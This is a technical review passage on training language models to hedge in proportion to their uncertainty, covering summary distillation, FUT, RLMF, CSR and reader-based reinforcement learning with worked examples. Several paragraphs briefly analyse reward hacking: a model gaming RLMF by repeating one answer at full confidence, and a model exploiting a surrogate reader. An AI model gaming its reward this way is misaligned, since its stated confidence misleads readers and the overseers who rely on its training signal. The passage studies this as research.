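Hedging and uncertainty also differ inside the network. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), Ji, Yu and colleagues studied activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, in three small models. They collected questions that a model answered with strong hedges or refusals, and others that it answered confidently. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the questions in each group, then subtracted one average from the other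 to get a direction in activation space.

Adding this direction while a model wrote its answer made the answer sound less certain, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Directions from three sets of questions were very similar from the middle layers on, and one taken from trivia questions also worked on the other two sets. The researchers therefore call the doubt that a model expresses a linear feature, meaning that they can raise or lower it by adding or subtracting a direction.

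The uncertainty these models express in words only partly matches their semantic uncertainty, which is how much the meaning of their answers varies between samples. The average correlation between verbal and semantic uncertainty was 0.28 to 0.34 for the three small models and 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B. Refusals lower these figures somewhat artificially, because a model that says "I don't know" in every sample expresses great uncertainty even though its samples all mean the same thing. On PopQA, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of the questions, the correlation was only 0.05.

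Confident wording is a warning sign of a false answer when the model's sampled answers vary. Ji and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict false answers from verbal uncertainty (how much the wording hedges) and semantic uncertainty (how much the samples vary in meaning). It did better than semantic uncertainty alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset, though often only slightly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.80 on trivia questions and from 0.71 to 0.76 on PopQA. For Qwen2.5 7B on PopQA, verbal uncertainty alone did as well as the combination. The study counted refusals as not false, so verbal uncertainty probably predicts false answers partly by identifying refusals.

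They also used the direction to correct the models' wording, adding more of it when semantic uncertainty exceeded verbal uncertainty. Confident false answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 32% to 22% of all answers, while correct answers fell from 49% to 46%. Only about a third of the drop in confident false answers came from false answers that were now hedged. The rest came from answers that were no longer false, mostly because refusals rose from 19% to 28%.

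This method measures verbal and semantic uncertainty once per question, but the answer to a single question, such as a request for a biography, can contain dozens of claims. To mark individual claims, the method would need a separate measurement and correction for each claim as the model writes it.

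## How can disagreement between samples be turned into hedged text?

If a model answers the same request 20 times, the answers usually agree on some claims and differ on others. In biographies, a claim's consistency across answers is a better guide to its relative accuracy than the model's own rating, but measuring it takes a lot of computation. Checking a biography of 35 claims against 20 others takes 700 comparisons, and the reader has to wait for them.

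Several training methods do the sampling in advance. Researchers sample many answers to each of a few thousand prompts, measure how often each claim recurs, and write the frequency into an answer as a hedge or a number. They then train the model on these answers. If the training works, the model writes suitable hedges in a single pass, even about subjects missing from the training data.

### An example with 20 biographies

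Suppose a model writes 20 short biographies of Marta Lindqvist, an invented scientist. All 20 call her a Swedish scientist. Eighteen say that she was born in Uppsala and two say Stockholm. Eight say that she studied chemistry, seven say botany, and five don't mention her field. Three add that she directed a botanical garden. A paragraph that merges the samples might read:

> Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish scientist, very likely born in Uppsala. She studied either chemistry or botany, with chemistry slightly more likely. She may also have directed a botanical garden.

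The request and this paragraph make one training example. By itself, it would only teach the model some sentences about Lindqvist. But across thousands of examples, hedges appear where the model's samples disagreed and nowhere else. To predict the hedges well, the model has to use some internal signal that correlates with the disagreement. It could also learn a shortcut, such as hedging every field of study.

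The paragraph suits only the model that generated the samples. Another model might produce "botany" in every sample, in which case its paragraph should omit that hedge.

There are several ways to turn the counts into probabilities:

| Claim | Share of all samples that make the claim | Share among samples that address the point | Share of all samples that don't contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Uppsala | 90% | 90% | 90% |
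| Studied chemistry | 40% | 53% | 65% |
| Studied botany | 35% | 47% | 60% |
| Directed a botanical garden | 15% | 100% | 100% |

The birthplace gets 90% in every column because every sample gives one. For the other claims, the result depends on how one counts samples that don't mention the claim. Counting only contradictions as disagreement gives chemistry and botany a total of 125%, even though this method treats them as incompatible, and it makes the botanical garden look certain. Counting omissions as disagreement lowers the scores too much for details that a short biography has no reason to include. With a short question such as "Where was Lindqvist born?", the columns nearly always match, because every sample has to address the same point.

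Drawing more samples also gives a more accurate estimate of how often the model makes a claim. If a model makes a claim 70% of the time, the share of samples that include it will typically be off by about 16 percentage points with eight samples, 10 points with 20 samples and 5 points with 100. Some of this error averages out over a large training set.

### Summary distillation

Band and colleagues use a second model to merge the samples, in a procedure they call summary distillation. They turned 10,000 trivia questions into requests such as "Write a paragraph about...". Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, answered each request eight times. It had only been trained to predict text, so its prompt included eight fact-checked answers as examples. Anthropic's Claude then merged the eight paragraphs into one and added statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared. Finally, the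 researchers fine-tuned Llama on the requests and merged paragraphs.

A merged paragraph can include rival answers with the likelihood of each. For example, if 90% of the samples name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, it can include both names and give the confidence in each. Confidence is expressed sometimes as a percentage and sometimes in words.

The merging step needs no information about which claims are true. Claude reads all eight paragraphs together and judges how often each claim appears, without a separate stage for extracting and counting claims. This handles paraphrases easily, but Claude may miscount, or its own knowledge may influence which claims it keeps.

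Merging also changes the model's answers. A model that named chemistry in some samples and botany in others learns to mention both every time. If someone samples it again to check its hedges, the new answers may look alike even though the model is no more certain than before. Band and colleagues cared less about preserving the original answers, because they used the fine-tuned model as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

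### Uncertainty Distillation

*Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) corrects the frequencies against known answers before training on them. In the main experiments, two small models answered 20,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and 20,000 from SocialIQA, which covers social situations. The models answered each question 100 times. A program then grouped answers with the same meaning, which is easy for multiple-choice questions, and counted the answers in each group.

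The researchers then compared how often each answer recurred across samples with whether it was correct. They used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the frequency rises. If answers that recur in 90% of samples are right only 70% of the time, the curve maps 90% to 70%. The corrected probability determines which of five labels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", follows the answer in the training text. The labels are therefore meant to reflect factual accuracy, although they are derived from the model's consistency.

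| Llama 3.2 3B | AUROC on MMLU | Accuracy on MMLU | AUROC on SocialIQA | Accuracy on SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted for its confidence | 0.55 | 61% | 0.55 | 69% |
| 20 samples grouped by meaning | 0.65 | 56% | 0.60 | 68% |
| Uncertainty Distillation | 0.74 | 53% | 0.78 | 65% |

The trained model ranked its answers better in one pass than sampling did with 20 answers. Ministral 8B, the other model, showed the same pattern with smaller gains. Llama scored 8 points lower on MMLU than with prompting, a substantial loss, though Hager and colleagues see no notable drop in accuracy.

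The correction against known answers made a large difference for Llama on SocialIQA, where the AUROC was only 0.68 without it. AUROC depends on order, and the correction curve can't reverse the order of two frequencies, so the difference probably comes from grouping the frequencies into five labels. If most answers recur in over 80% of samples, nearly all of them get "very high confidence" without the correction, and the correction spreads them over more labels. For smaller models that were already well calibrated, the correction had no clear effect.

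The researchers also had to decide how many wrong answers to include in the training data. Without wrong answers, a model sees few examples of low confidence, but training on them also teaches it to answer incorrectly. In a test with a small model called Instruct-T5, allowing up to three wrong answers per question raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.76 but cut accuracy from 53% to 45%.

Hager and colleagues suggest that the method could give each claim in a longer answer its own confidence, but they tested only short answers.

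### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema and colleagues set out to add hedges without changing the model's beliefs, meaning how often it gives each answer. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT) has five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split the answer into claims.
3. For each claim, calculate the share of the model's other samples that don't contradict it.
4. Add the hedge that matches this share in the word-to-probability table.
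5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer.

The researchers repeat these steps for every sample, including the unusual ones. Suppose the 20 samples about Lindqvist give only her birthplace, and 18 give Uppsala while two give Stockholm. Each Uppsala answer matches 17 of the other 19, so its confidence is 89% and its hedge is "very likely". Each Stockholm answer matches only one of the other 19, so its confidence is 5% and its hedge is "impossible". A model that learned perfectly from these 20 examples would still give Uppsala 90% of the time and Stockholm 10%.

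Let y be an answer, f(y) its hedged version, and n(·) a function that extracts an answer's content, ignoring hedges and wording. Hedging doesn't alter the content, so n(f(y)) = n(y) for every sample. The hedged answers therefore have the same distribution of content as the originals.

This also explains the "almost impossible" film director mentioned earlier. A person who thought a name was that unlikely wouldn't offer it. FUT is designed to keep it, and on obscure questions even the model's preferred answer may appear in few samples.

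In the experiments, each model answered each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. The researchers skipped the second step because over 98% of the answers made only one claim. Another model, Mistral 12B, then rewrote the answers to include the hedges. In a simpler variant, a program appended a fixed sentence such as "It is likely." The table shows results for OLMo2 13B, an open model, on PopQA and two other sets of factual questions.

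| OLMo2 13B | cMFG on PopQA | Accuracy on PopQA | Accuracy on Natural Questions | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Prompt that asks for hedges | 0.58 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| FUT, hedge woven in | 0.78 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| FUT, hedge appended | 0.73 | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

Accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 3.6 points compared with the ordinary prompt, and by 1.8 to 6.9 points compared with the prompt that asks for hedges. An answer counts as accurate here if a correct answer appears anywhere in the text, so it can count even if it names two candidates or calls the right name "impossible".

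The rise from 0.52 to 0.78 is large, but a model that always gave 60% confidence could score 0.74. FUT's hedges did vary, from "impossible" in a third of the answers to "certain" in 2%. The trained model was less faithful than the original on 94 of 932 questions. The largest drops came on consistent answers, where the original appropriately sounded certain and the trained model hedged too much.

To test whether the model's beliefs had changed, the researchers sampled 20 answers before and after training, grouped them by meaning and compared the groups. The differences were small, and appending hedges changed the answers less than switching to the prompt that asks for hedges did.

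Two details weaken this evidence. On ten hand-checked questions, the automatic grouping agreed only moderately with people's grouping after correcting for chance (an adjusted Rand index of 0.48, where 1 is perfect). The researchers also balanced the training data across confidence levels. If that gives rare answers more weight than they had in the original samples, training could make the model produce them more often, and the argument that training leaves its beliefs unchanged would no longer hold exactly.

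FUT can also reduce accuracy much more on other models. When Liu, Caciularu and colleagues applied it to Qwen3 8B with the original code, average accuracy on ten datasets fell from 55% to 38%, though for Llama 3.1 8B it stayed at 31%. They were comparing FUT with their own method, but they repeated the recommended search for training settings.

### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

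Liu, Caciularu and colleagues train the model to write a number from 0 to 1 after each sentence, and reward it when the number matches how consistently its samples support the sentence. They call the method reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF). It samples 32 answers to each prompt for GRPO and uses the same answers to measure consistency.

Before the reinforcement learning, the model learns the format by supervised fine-tuning on its own answers, with the measured consistency written after each sentence. It then trains on 2,000 PopQA questions. The main reward is:

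faithfulness reward = average over sentences of 1 − (stated confidence − consistency)²

If a sentence has a consistency of 0.9 and the model outputs a confidence of 0.6, the reward for that sentence is 0.91. The reward would be 1 if the model output 0.9. This reward has a weight of 12. Rewards for correct answers and for factual calibration have a weight of 1 each, so the method does use correctness labels. The model also gets rewards for keeping to the format.

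The metacognitive part concerns how well the model judges its own performance. After each answer, the model estimates how well its stated confidence matches its real confidence. The researchers compare this estimate with the share of sentences whose score was within 0.1 of the measured consistency:

Z = 1 − (estimated match − actual match)²

Suppose an answer has four sentences and three of the scores are close enough, so the actual match is 0.75. If the model estimates 0.95, Z is 0.96, and if it estimates 0.25, Z is 0.75. GRPO reinforces an answer according to its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the group's average. When an answer's faithfulness reward is above average, RLMF multiplies that part of the advantage by 1 + Z (1.96 or 1.75 in this example). Below-average answers keep their original advantage.

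The model's self-judgment also determines which questions are used for training. The model first answers many questions with ordinary hedges and rates how well its wording matches its confidence. Half of the training questions are the ones with the highest ratings, and the other half are the ones with the lowest.

In the table, plain reinforcement learning uses the same preparation, questions and rewards as RLMF but doesn't multiply the advantage. The scores are averages over ten datasets. The Brier score compares the model's intrinsic confidence, not its stated confidence, with the truth.

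| Model | cMFG* | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B, plain reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |

RLMF made both models much more faithful without reducing accuracy. On PopQA, the RLMF-trained models' stated scores tracked consistency at every level, whereas FUT and the original models did poorly when consistency was low. Tracking consistency at every level is better evidence of faithfulness than a high average alone.

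It is less clear how much of the gain comes from metacognition. Plain reinforcement learning often made the models write gibberish after an unclosed tag, so Qwen's score of 0.51 may partly reflect a training failure. For Llama, the gap between the two methods was only 0.07, and it disappeared when the researchers calculated Z from the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, which gave 0.77. Multiplying the advantage also gives good answers more weight in general, which could help even if the model's self-judgments were useless.

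The supervised training before RLMF alone raised Llama's cMFG* from 0.60 to 0.72, half of the total gain. Without it, Qwen averaged 0.69 after RLMF instead of 0.83. This training used the model's own answers to 200 questions from each of the ten test datasets, so the good results on datasets other than PopQA are not purely due to generalization.

The Brier scores show how useful faithful confidence would be to a reader. Qwen's score of 0.19 is better than the roughly 0.25 it would get by always stating its average accuracy. Llama's score of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.24 it would get that way, so even perfectly faithful numbers from Llama would be poor probabilities.

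FUT takes its target from the original model's samples, but in RLMF the target changes as the model learns. A model could earn the full faithfulness reward by giving the same answer every time and stating a confidence of 1.0, even if the answer were wrong. The rewards for correctness and factual calibration discourage this, but they have much less weight.

After training, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, can rewrite the numbers as hedges. It receives the answer, suitable hedges for each score and a description of the intended style. The same trained model can therefore serve different readers, but each answer needs an extra step. Average cMFG* hardly changed, at 0.83 for Qwen and 0.82 for Llama. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also judged how decisive the rewritten sentences sounded, and it probably interpreted the hedges the same way in both tasks.

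### From one claim to many

The four methods differ in what they need and in how close their training answers are to a biography:

| Method | Samples per prompt | Correctness labels | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary distillation | 8 | No | A paragraph with hedges and percentages |
| Uncertainty Distillation | 100 in the main tests | Yes | A short answer with one of five labels |
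| FUT | 10 | No | A short answer with one of nine hedges |
| RLMF | 32 | Yes, with a small weight | A number after each sentence |

Only summary distillation trains on paragraphs with many hedged claims. The other methods mostly avoid the problem of matching claims across samples, because all the answers to a short question are about the same thing. In a biography of Lindqvist, a program has to determine whether "trained as a chemist" and "took a degree in botany" conflict, or whether he or she may have done both.

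Matching is imperfect even for short answers. The tests of FUT used GPT-5 to measure consistency, and it was right on 92 of the 100 pairs that Eikema and colleagues checked by hand. At that rate, one or two of the 20 comparisons for a claim would be wrong. Hedges cause more errors because a model may read "almost impossible" as a contradiction, so the researchers told GPT-5 to remove hedges before comparing two answers. Testing one model on about 1,000 short questions cost about $25, and biographies with 35 claims each would need 35 times as many comparisons.

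A frequency for each claim also doesn't show which claims occur together. For example, the three biographies that mention a botanical garden may all say that Lindqvist studied botany. A merged text could then call her a probable chemist who may have directed a botanical garden, a combination found in none of the samples. The risk is greater when two people share a name, because the samples may describe both. A careful summary would read "if she was a botanist, she may have directed a botanical garden", but none of the methods requires this.

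### Repetitive hedges

A biography in which every sentence begins "It is likely that" is tiring to read, and readers may stop noticing the hedges. Faithfulness scores don't penalize this repetition or reward varied wording.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues found that FUT repeated hedges and sentence structures, especially in longer answers. Their human evaluators preferred the rewritten RLMF answers to FUT's in at least 95% of comparisons for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability to the context. FUT was easy to beat here because it uses only nine phrases and the rewriting model was told to avoid repetition.

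Summary distillation starts with more varied text, but that variety may not last through reinforcement learning. After that stage, Band and colleagues' model ended several of its published sample answers with "While the specifics are unclear to me, I am certain that", followed by a claim so vague that the seemingly informative statement of confidence told the reader almost nothing. For instance, a biography of a drug trafficker ends with certainty about "a lasting legacy of violence and crime".

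### Consistent errors

If all 20 biographies said that Lindqvist won a prize she never won, all of these methods except Uncertainty Distillation would train the model to state this confidently, as with Meitner's supposed Nobel Prize. RLMF's smaller rewards only weakly discourage such errors, and Uncertainty Distillation can lower confidence in the false claim only by lowering it for every claim that appears in all the samples, including true ones.

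In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to train a model so that its samples agree on correct answers but not on wrong ones. A reward for correctness alone gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the wrong answers match. A model can therefore learn to repeat one wrong answer, which then looks as reliable as a correct one. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), adds a reward based on p, the share of the other samples that agree with an answer. A correct answer gets p and a wrong one gets 1 − p. With eight samples, a wrong answer shared by five of the other seven gets 0.29, and a wrong answer found in no other sample gets 1.

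CSR still needs the reward for correctness. Without it, a model that gets most answers wrong can earn a high reward by making its wrong answers different from one another. The researchers therefore gradually increase the weight of the agreement reward during training.

### Is written confidence reliable enough?

CSR doesn't train the model to write its confidence, so anyone who wants to know it has to sample several answers and measure how much they agree. Yu and colleagues chose this approach because they consider written confidence an unreliable way to tell how uncertain a model is.

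The evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B after training with RLCR, a method that rewards a model when its stated confidence matches its correctness. For a single answer, the model assigned substantial probability to several different confidence scores, so the score it wrote depended partly on chance. Scores also varied widely among answers that had the same meaning but different wording, and they didn't track how often that meaning recurred.

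Sampling from the CSR-trained Llama also gave better confidence scores than those written by the RLCR model. On average over four sets of factual questions, the ECE was 0.108 for sampling and 0.163 for the written scores, and the AUROC was 0.83 and 0.70. But for Mistral, the scores from Rewarding Doubt, another method that trains stated confidence, were almost as good as those from CSR, with an ECE of 0.133 against 0.130 and an AUROC of 0.80 for both. Written confidence can therefore compete with sampling, although the Mistral trained with Rewarding Doubt was less accurate than the one trained with CSR.

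The objection is also weaker against FUT and RLMF because, unlike RLCR, they train a model to report how often its answers recur. Yu and colleagues note that both methods use this target, but they didn't test either one. When Eikema and colleagues sampled FUT's answers at random instead of always taking the most probable next word, its cMFG fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The drop should have been bigger if chance largely determined the hedges.

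Using CSR on long answers would bring back the extra computation that these training methods are meant to avoid, since each biography would have to be compared with several others and their claims matched. A sensible compromise is to let the model write its confidence for every claim and resample only the claims that matter most to the reader. If "probably born in Uppsala" is important, asking "Where was Marta Lindqvist born?" 20 times takes little compute, and the answers are easy to match.

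## How can a model be rewarded for what its reader can predict?

Summary distillation teaches a model to hedge according to how often its samples agree, but it doesn't check those hedges against the facts. Band and colleagues follow it with reinforcement learning that rewards the model based on a reader's forecasts. The reader sees a paragraph from the model and later forecasts the answer to a question on the same subject. The reward is higher when the forecast gives the correct answer a high probability.

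### Scoring the forecast instead of the text

Suppose a paragraph about Lise Meitner includes the sentence "I estimate a 60% chance that she died in Cambridge and a 40% chance that she died in Stockholm". A reader who relies on this paragraph and is later asked where Meitner died would give Cambridge a 60% chance and Stockholm 40%. Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if its texts lead readers to make calibrated forecasts, meaning that answers they give a 60% chance are right about 60% of the time.

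The strictest version of the definition applies to the whole forecast. Among all questions with a 60/40 forecast, the first answer must be right in 60% of cases and the second in 40%. A weaker version, confidence calibration, applies only to the answer with the highest probability. The experiments measure this weaker version, with an ECE calculated from readers' top answers.

A reader's forecast is much easier to score than a paragraph, because the question has a known answer. The reader interprets the text while answering, so nobody has to split it into claims or assign a number to "probably". The method also avoids fact-checkers that reject true claims, because the training data can come from any collection of questions and answers.

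The drawback is that calibration depends on the reader as well as the model. People read hedges differently, so the same text can be calibrated for one reader and overconfident for another. Calibration also depends on which questions are asked, because a false claim that no question covers doesn't affect the score.

### Why calibrated forecasts help with decisions

Suppose a reader can either answer a question or say "I don't know". A wrong answer loses 1 point and "I don't know" loses 0.2, the same ratio as in the earlier example of spending one minute on a check to avoid losing five. Answering is worth it only if the top answer has a probability above 80%. If the forecasts are calibrated, no other threshold gives a lower average loss, and the reader can calculate that loss in advance. Band and colleagues derive both guarantees from a theorem by Zhao and colleagues. Stricter versions of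 calibration extend them to more kinds of decisions.

These guarantees compare different ways of using the same forecasts, so the forecasts may still be useless. Model A from the first section, which assigns 60% confidence to everything, meets the condition, but its reader should always say "I don't know". Training therefore needs a score that also rewards the model for telling right answers from wrong ones.

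Proper scoring rules reward a model for what its reader can predict. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) connects these rules to decisions when the outcome is yes or no. If someone uses a forecast to choose the best action in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, scoring the forecast by the resulting payoff always gives a proper scoring rule. Every proper scoring rule with values between 0 and 1 also corresponds to some decision, so choosing a scoring rule means choosing which decisions matter most.

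### The log score by hand

Band and colleagues use the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. It is 0 for complete certainty in the correct answer and negative otherwise. Suppose the correct answer is A in 60% of cases and B in the rest:

| Forecast for A and B | Score if A is correct | Score if B is correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
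| 50% and 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 60% and 40% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 80% and 20% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.78 |
| 95% and 5% | −0.05 | −3.00 | −1.23 |

For example, the average in the last row is 0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05 = −0.03 − 1.20 = −1.23. Text that leads the reader to 95% scores better than honest text when A is correct, but loses so much when A is wrong that honest text has the higher average. The average score changes little near the honest forecast and falls steeply near certainty, so it mainly discourages false certainty.

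A single trivia question has a fixed answer, so the 60% describes a group of questions that the model can't tell apart. If the model learns to distinguish them, it can get a higher reward. If each claim is treated as a yes-or-no question, Model A would average −0.67 and the more informative Model B would average −0.32, even though Model B has the worse ECE.

In theory, the same forecast earns the best expected score under every strictly proper rule, but training with different rules can produce different models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five such rules as rewards for training GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to forecast events. The log score gave the lowest ECE, while the Brier score gave the best Brier score and AUROC. Band and colleagues' choice of rule may therefore have favoured ECE, the measure they report.

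### The training loop

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Take a trivia question and its answer from TriviaQA. Claude 2 has turned the question into an open request, for instance for a paragraph about a classic book whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship.
2. The model, Llama 2 7B after summary distillation, writes a paragraph in response to the request.
3. A surrogate reader, which stands in for a person, receives the paragraph and the original question and forecasts the answer.
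4. The log score and two penalties determine the reward.
5. PPO uses the reward to update the model.

Claude could act as the reader here too, but it would have had to read about 770,000 paragraphs during training (1,500 updates with 512 paragraphs each). Band and colleagues therefore trained two smaller models to imitate Claude's forecasts. The first, based on RedPajama 3B, extracts every answer to the question from the paragraph. The second, which starts as a copy of the distilled Llama model, assigns a probability to each answer.

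In one published example, the trained model gives a 75% chance to the book being *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% to another book. *Treasure Island* is correct, so the log score is ln 0.75, or −0.29.

Because the surrogate assesses each answer separately, its probabilities may not add up to 1. A paragraph that made both A and B look certain would then get a perfect log score whichever was correct. A normalization penalty prevents this:

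reward = ln(probability of the correct answer) − 5 × |1 − sum of all probabilities| + 5

If A and B both get 100%, the sum is 2 and the penalty is 5. Any weight above 1 makes honest forecasts optimal, because multiplying every probability by a factor Z greater than 1 raises the log score by ln Z, which is always less than the Z − 1 it adds to the gap. The constant 5 at the end doesn't change which forecast is best, but the researchers found that it reduced reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better. They treat probabilities below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so the log score can't fall below −9.2.

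The other penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows as the model's writing becomes less like the distilled model's. It is meant to stop the model from producing unusual text that the surrogate misinterprets.

### Why the trained model lists rival answers

The reward formula has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time when it names A, and it writes "I am 80% sure that it was A" without naming an alternative. The surrogate extracts only A, so the probabilities add up to 0.8 and the penalty is 1. Leaving out the constant, the average reward is:

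0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × (−9.2) − 1 = −3.0

If the model claimed to be certain of A, it would earn 0.2 × (−9.2) = −1.8, which is better. It would earn the most by also naming the rival answer. If B is correct in all the remaining cases, "80% A, 20% B" earns −0.5.

The formula thus favours lists of named answers that add up to 100%, and it penalizes a simple hedge on one claim. The published samples fit this. One gives a 70% chance that a disease involves the gene HEXA and 30% that it involves GAA, and another splits the probability 50%, 25% and 25% among possible inventions of Hiram Percy Maxim. Such lists are useful when the alternatives are plausible, but a biography with three candidates for every date would be hard to read, and readers often need only "80% sure".

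### Results on questions

The main comparison is with a model that Band and colleagues trained for accuracy. They also started this model from Llama 2 7B and trained it with PPO on the same questions, but its reward depended only on whether the paragraph gave the correct answer. Each table cell shows accuracy followed by ECE. In the first five rows, accuracy is the share of questions for which the reader's top answer was correct.

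| Test | Trained for accuracy | After summary distillation | After reader-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Claude as reader | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Jeopardy (general knowledge) | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
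| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Biographies, per claim | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The large gap between the first and last columns partly results from how the researchers calculated ECE. The model trained for accuracy doesn't hedge, so they set its confidence to 100%, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate. Nearly any sensible hedging would lower that figure. The improvement over summary distillation is better evidence for the reward, since both models hedge. On TriviaQA, reader-based training reduced ECE by about a third and raised accuracy by almost four points.

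Two other comparisons on TriviaQA also support the method. Sampling eight paragraphs for each request and having Claude merge them gave an accuracy of 63.7% and an ECE of 0.112, and the trained model did as well in a single pass. GPT-4, a much more capable model, was right far more often, but its ECE was 0.212 when the prompt asked for probabilities. Adding eight merged paragraphs to the prompt as examples lowered GPT-4's ECE to 0.119, nearly matching the trained model's calibration, with an accuracy of 80.4%.

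The trained model lowered its confidence too little on difficult subjects. If all its calibration error came from overconfidence, its average confidence would equal its accuracy plus its ECE. That estimate is 73% to 78% on all four sets of questions, although accuracy ranged from 39% to 66%. In both published BioASQ examples, the model gives its first choice 70% confidence, but in one that choice is wrong and the correct answer gets 10%. The model may have learned how often it is right about trivia more than it learned to recognize what it doesn't know.

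Band and colleagues show that the trained model uses a wide range of confidence levels on TriviaQA, with accuracy close to each level, so it isn't another Model A. But their tables contain no Brier scores or AUROC. They rejected the log score for evaluation because it becomes infinite when a reader assigns the correct answer zero probability. The Brier score stays finite in that case, and it would have shown how much of the gain came from better separation of right and wrong answers.

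### What the human readers did

The test with "human readers" is less realistic than it sounds. Crowdworkers saw the question, the paragraph and the correct answer, then reported the highest probability the paragraph gave to any answer and whether that answer was correct. This measures whether people read the same confidence in a paragraph as Claude does, not whether they make better decisions after reading it.

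The researchers also selected workers who read in the expected way. Of 117 candidates, 32 passed a first test, and the 15 who did best on a longer test did the main task. All test examples had unambiguous confidence statements. The researchers later removed five of the 15 because their agreement with Claude had dropped sharply. Even so, the correlation between human and Claude readings of the trained model's confidence was only 0.63. The correlation between different workers' readings was 0.89, in a small sample of paragraphs that more than one worker rated.

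ECE was still almost the same with human readers (0.116) as with Claude (0.108), so there is no sign that the model exploited the surrogate by writing text that only Claude would read as calibrated. This evidence is good for percentages, which make up many of the model's confidence statements, but weaker for phrases such as "fairly certain".

Band and colleagues' surrogate also produces only one forecast per paragraph, while Yeh and colleagues treat the interpretation of a hedge as a distribution across readers. Averaging the reward over different readers would give a model a reason to prefer numbers or unambiguous hedges, which people interpret alike. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true. If every reader takes the text to mean 70%, the average log score is −0.61. If half of them read it as 90% and the other half as 50%, the average reading is still 70% but the score falls to −0.73.

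### Biographies and the claims that no question tests

The biography test comes closest to claim-by-claim confidence. The model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, a task it was not trained on. Claude split the paragraphs into claims, removed the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It used percentages as stated and converted hedges with a published list that gives "likely" 75% and "possible" 30%. In the list that Eikema and colleagues used, "possible" starts at 40%, so another mapping might have given a different ECE.

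Reader-based training lowered ECE from 0.301 to 0.266, a much smaller reduction than summary distillation had already achieved. Accuracy rose to 46.8%, partly because the model's claims were less precise. An ECE of 0.266 is still large, since always stating the average accuracy would give an ECE of about zero.

One likely reason for the small gain is that the reward depends on only one question per paragraph. In the *Treasure Island* example, that question is about the title, so the model could add several false statements about the plot, all with "90% confidence", without changing the reward. Hedges on other claims can improve only if the model applies to them what it learns from the claims that affect the reward. But the relative gain was just as small on BioASQ, where each paragraph did have one relevant question, so unfamiliar subjects may be just as important a reason.

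The trained model made several mistakes in a biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula One designer. It gave 75% confidence to the statement that Byrne was a chief designer "for Formula 1 teams like Ferrari and McLaren", which combines a true claim with a false one. It expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, but he was born in South Africa. It gave 90% confidence to the statement that he has won design awards including the Loeb Award, which is a prize for business journalism.

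One remedy is to ask several questions about each text. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) does this for long texts by pairing each request with a set of questions and rewarding the model for the share that a reader model answers correctly from the text. This reward measures only how informative the text is, so a guess that leads the reader to the right answer gets full credit whether the model hedges it or states it as fact. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) also rewards a model when a listener can answer a question from its summary, but the model can see the source passage, so it has little reason to express doubt. Replacing the share of correct answers with an average log score would still cover several questions per text and would also reward calibration.

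### Readers who already know something

Band and colleagues were interested in people who rely heavily on the model, so they told all their readers, human and simulated, to ignore what they already knew. Without this instruction, a knowledgeable reader might forecast well after reading a bad text, and the model would get the credit.

Language models find the instruction hard to follow. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) gave it to a model that had to judge how convincing an answer sounded. The model struggled, especially when it had written the answer itself. They therefore replaced the answer with a placeholder, so that only the wording around it could influence the judgement. Band and colleagues' method can't use a placeholder because its reader has to report the answer. It may need one less, though, because a reader that copies "70%" from a paragraph has little opportunity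 to add its own opinion.

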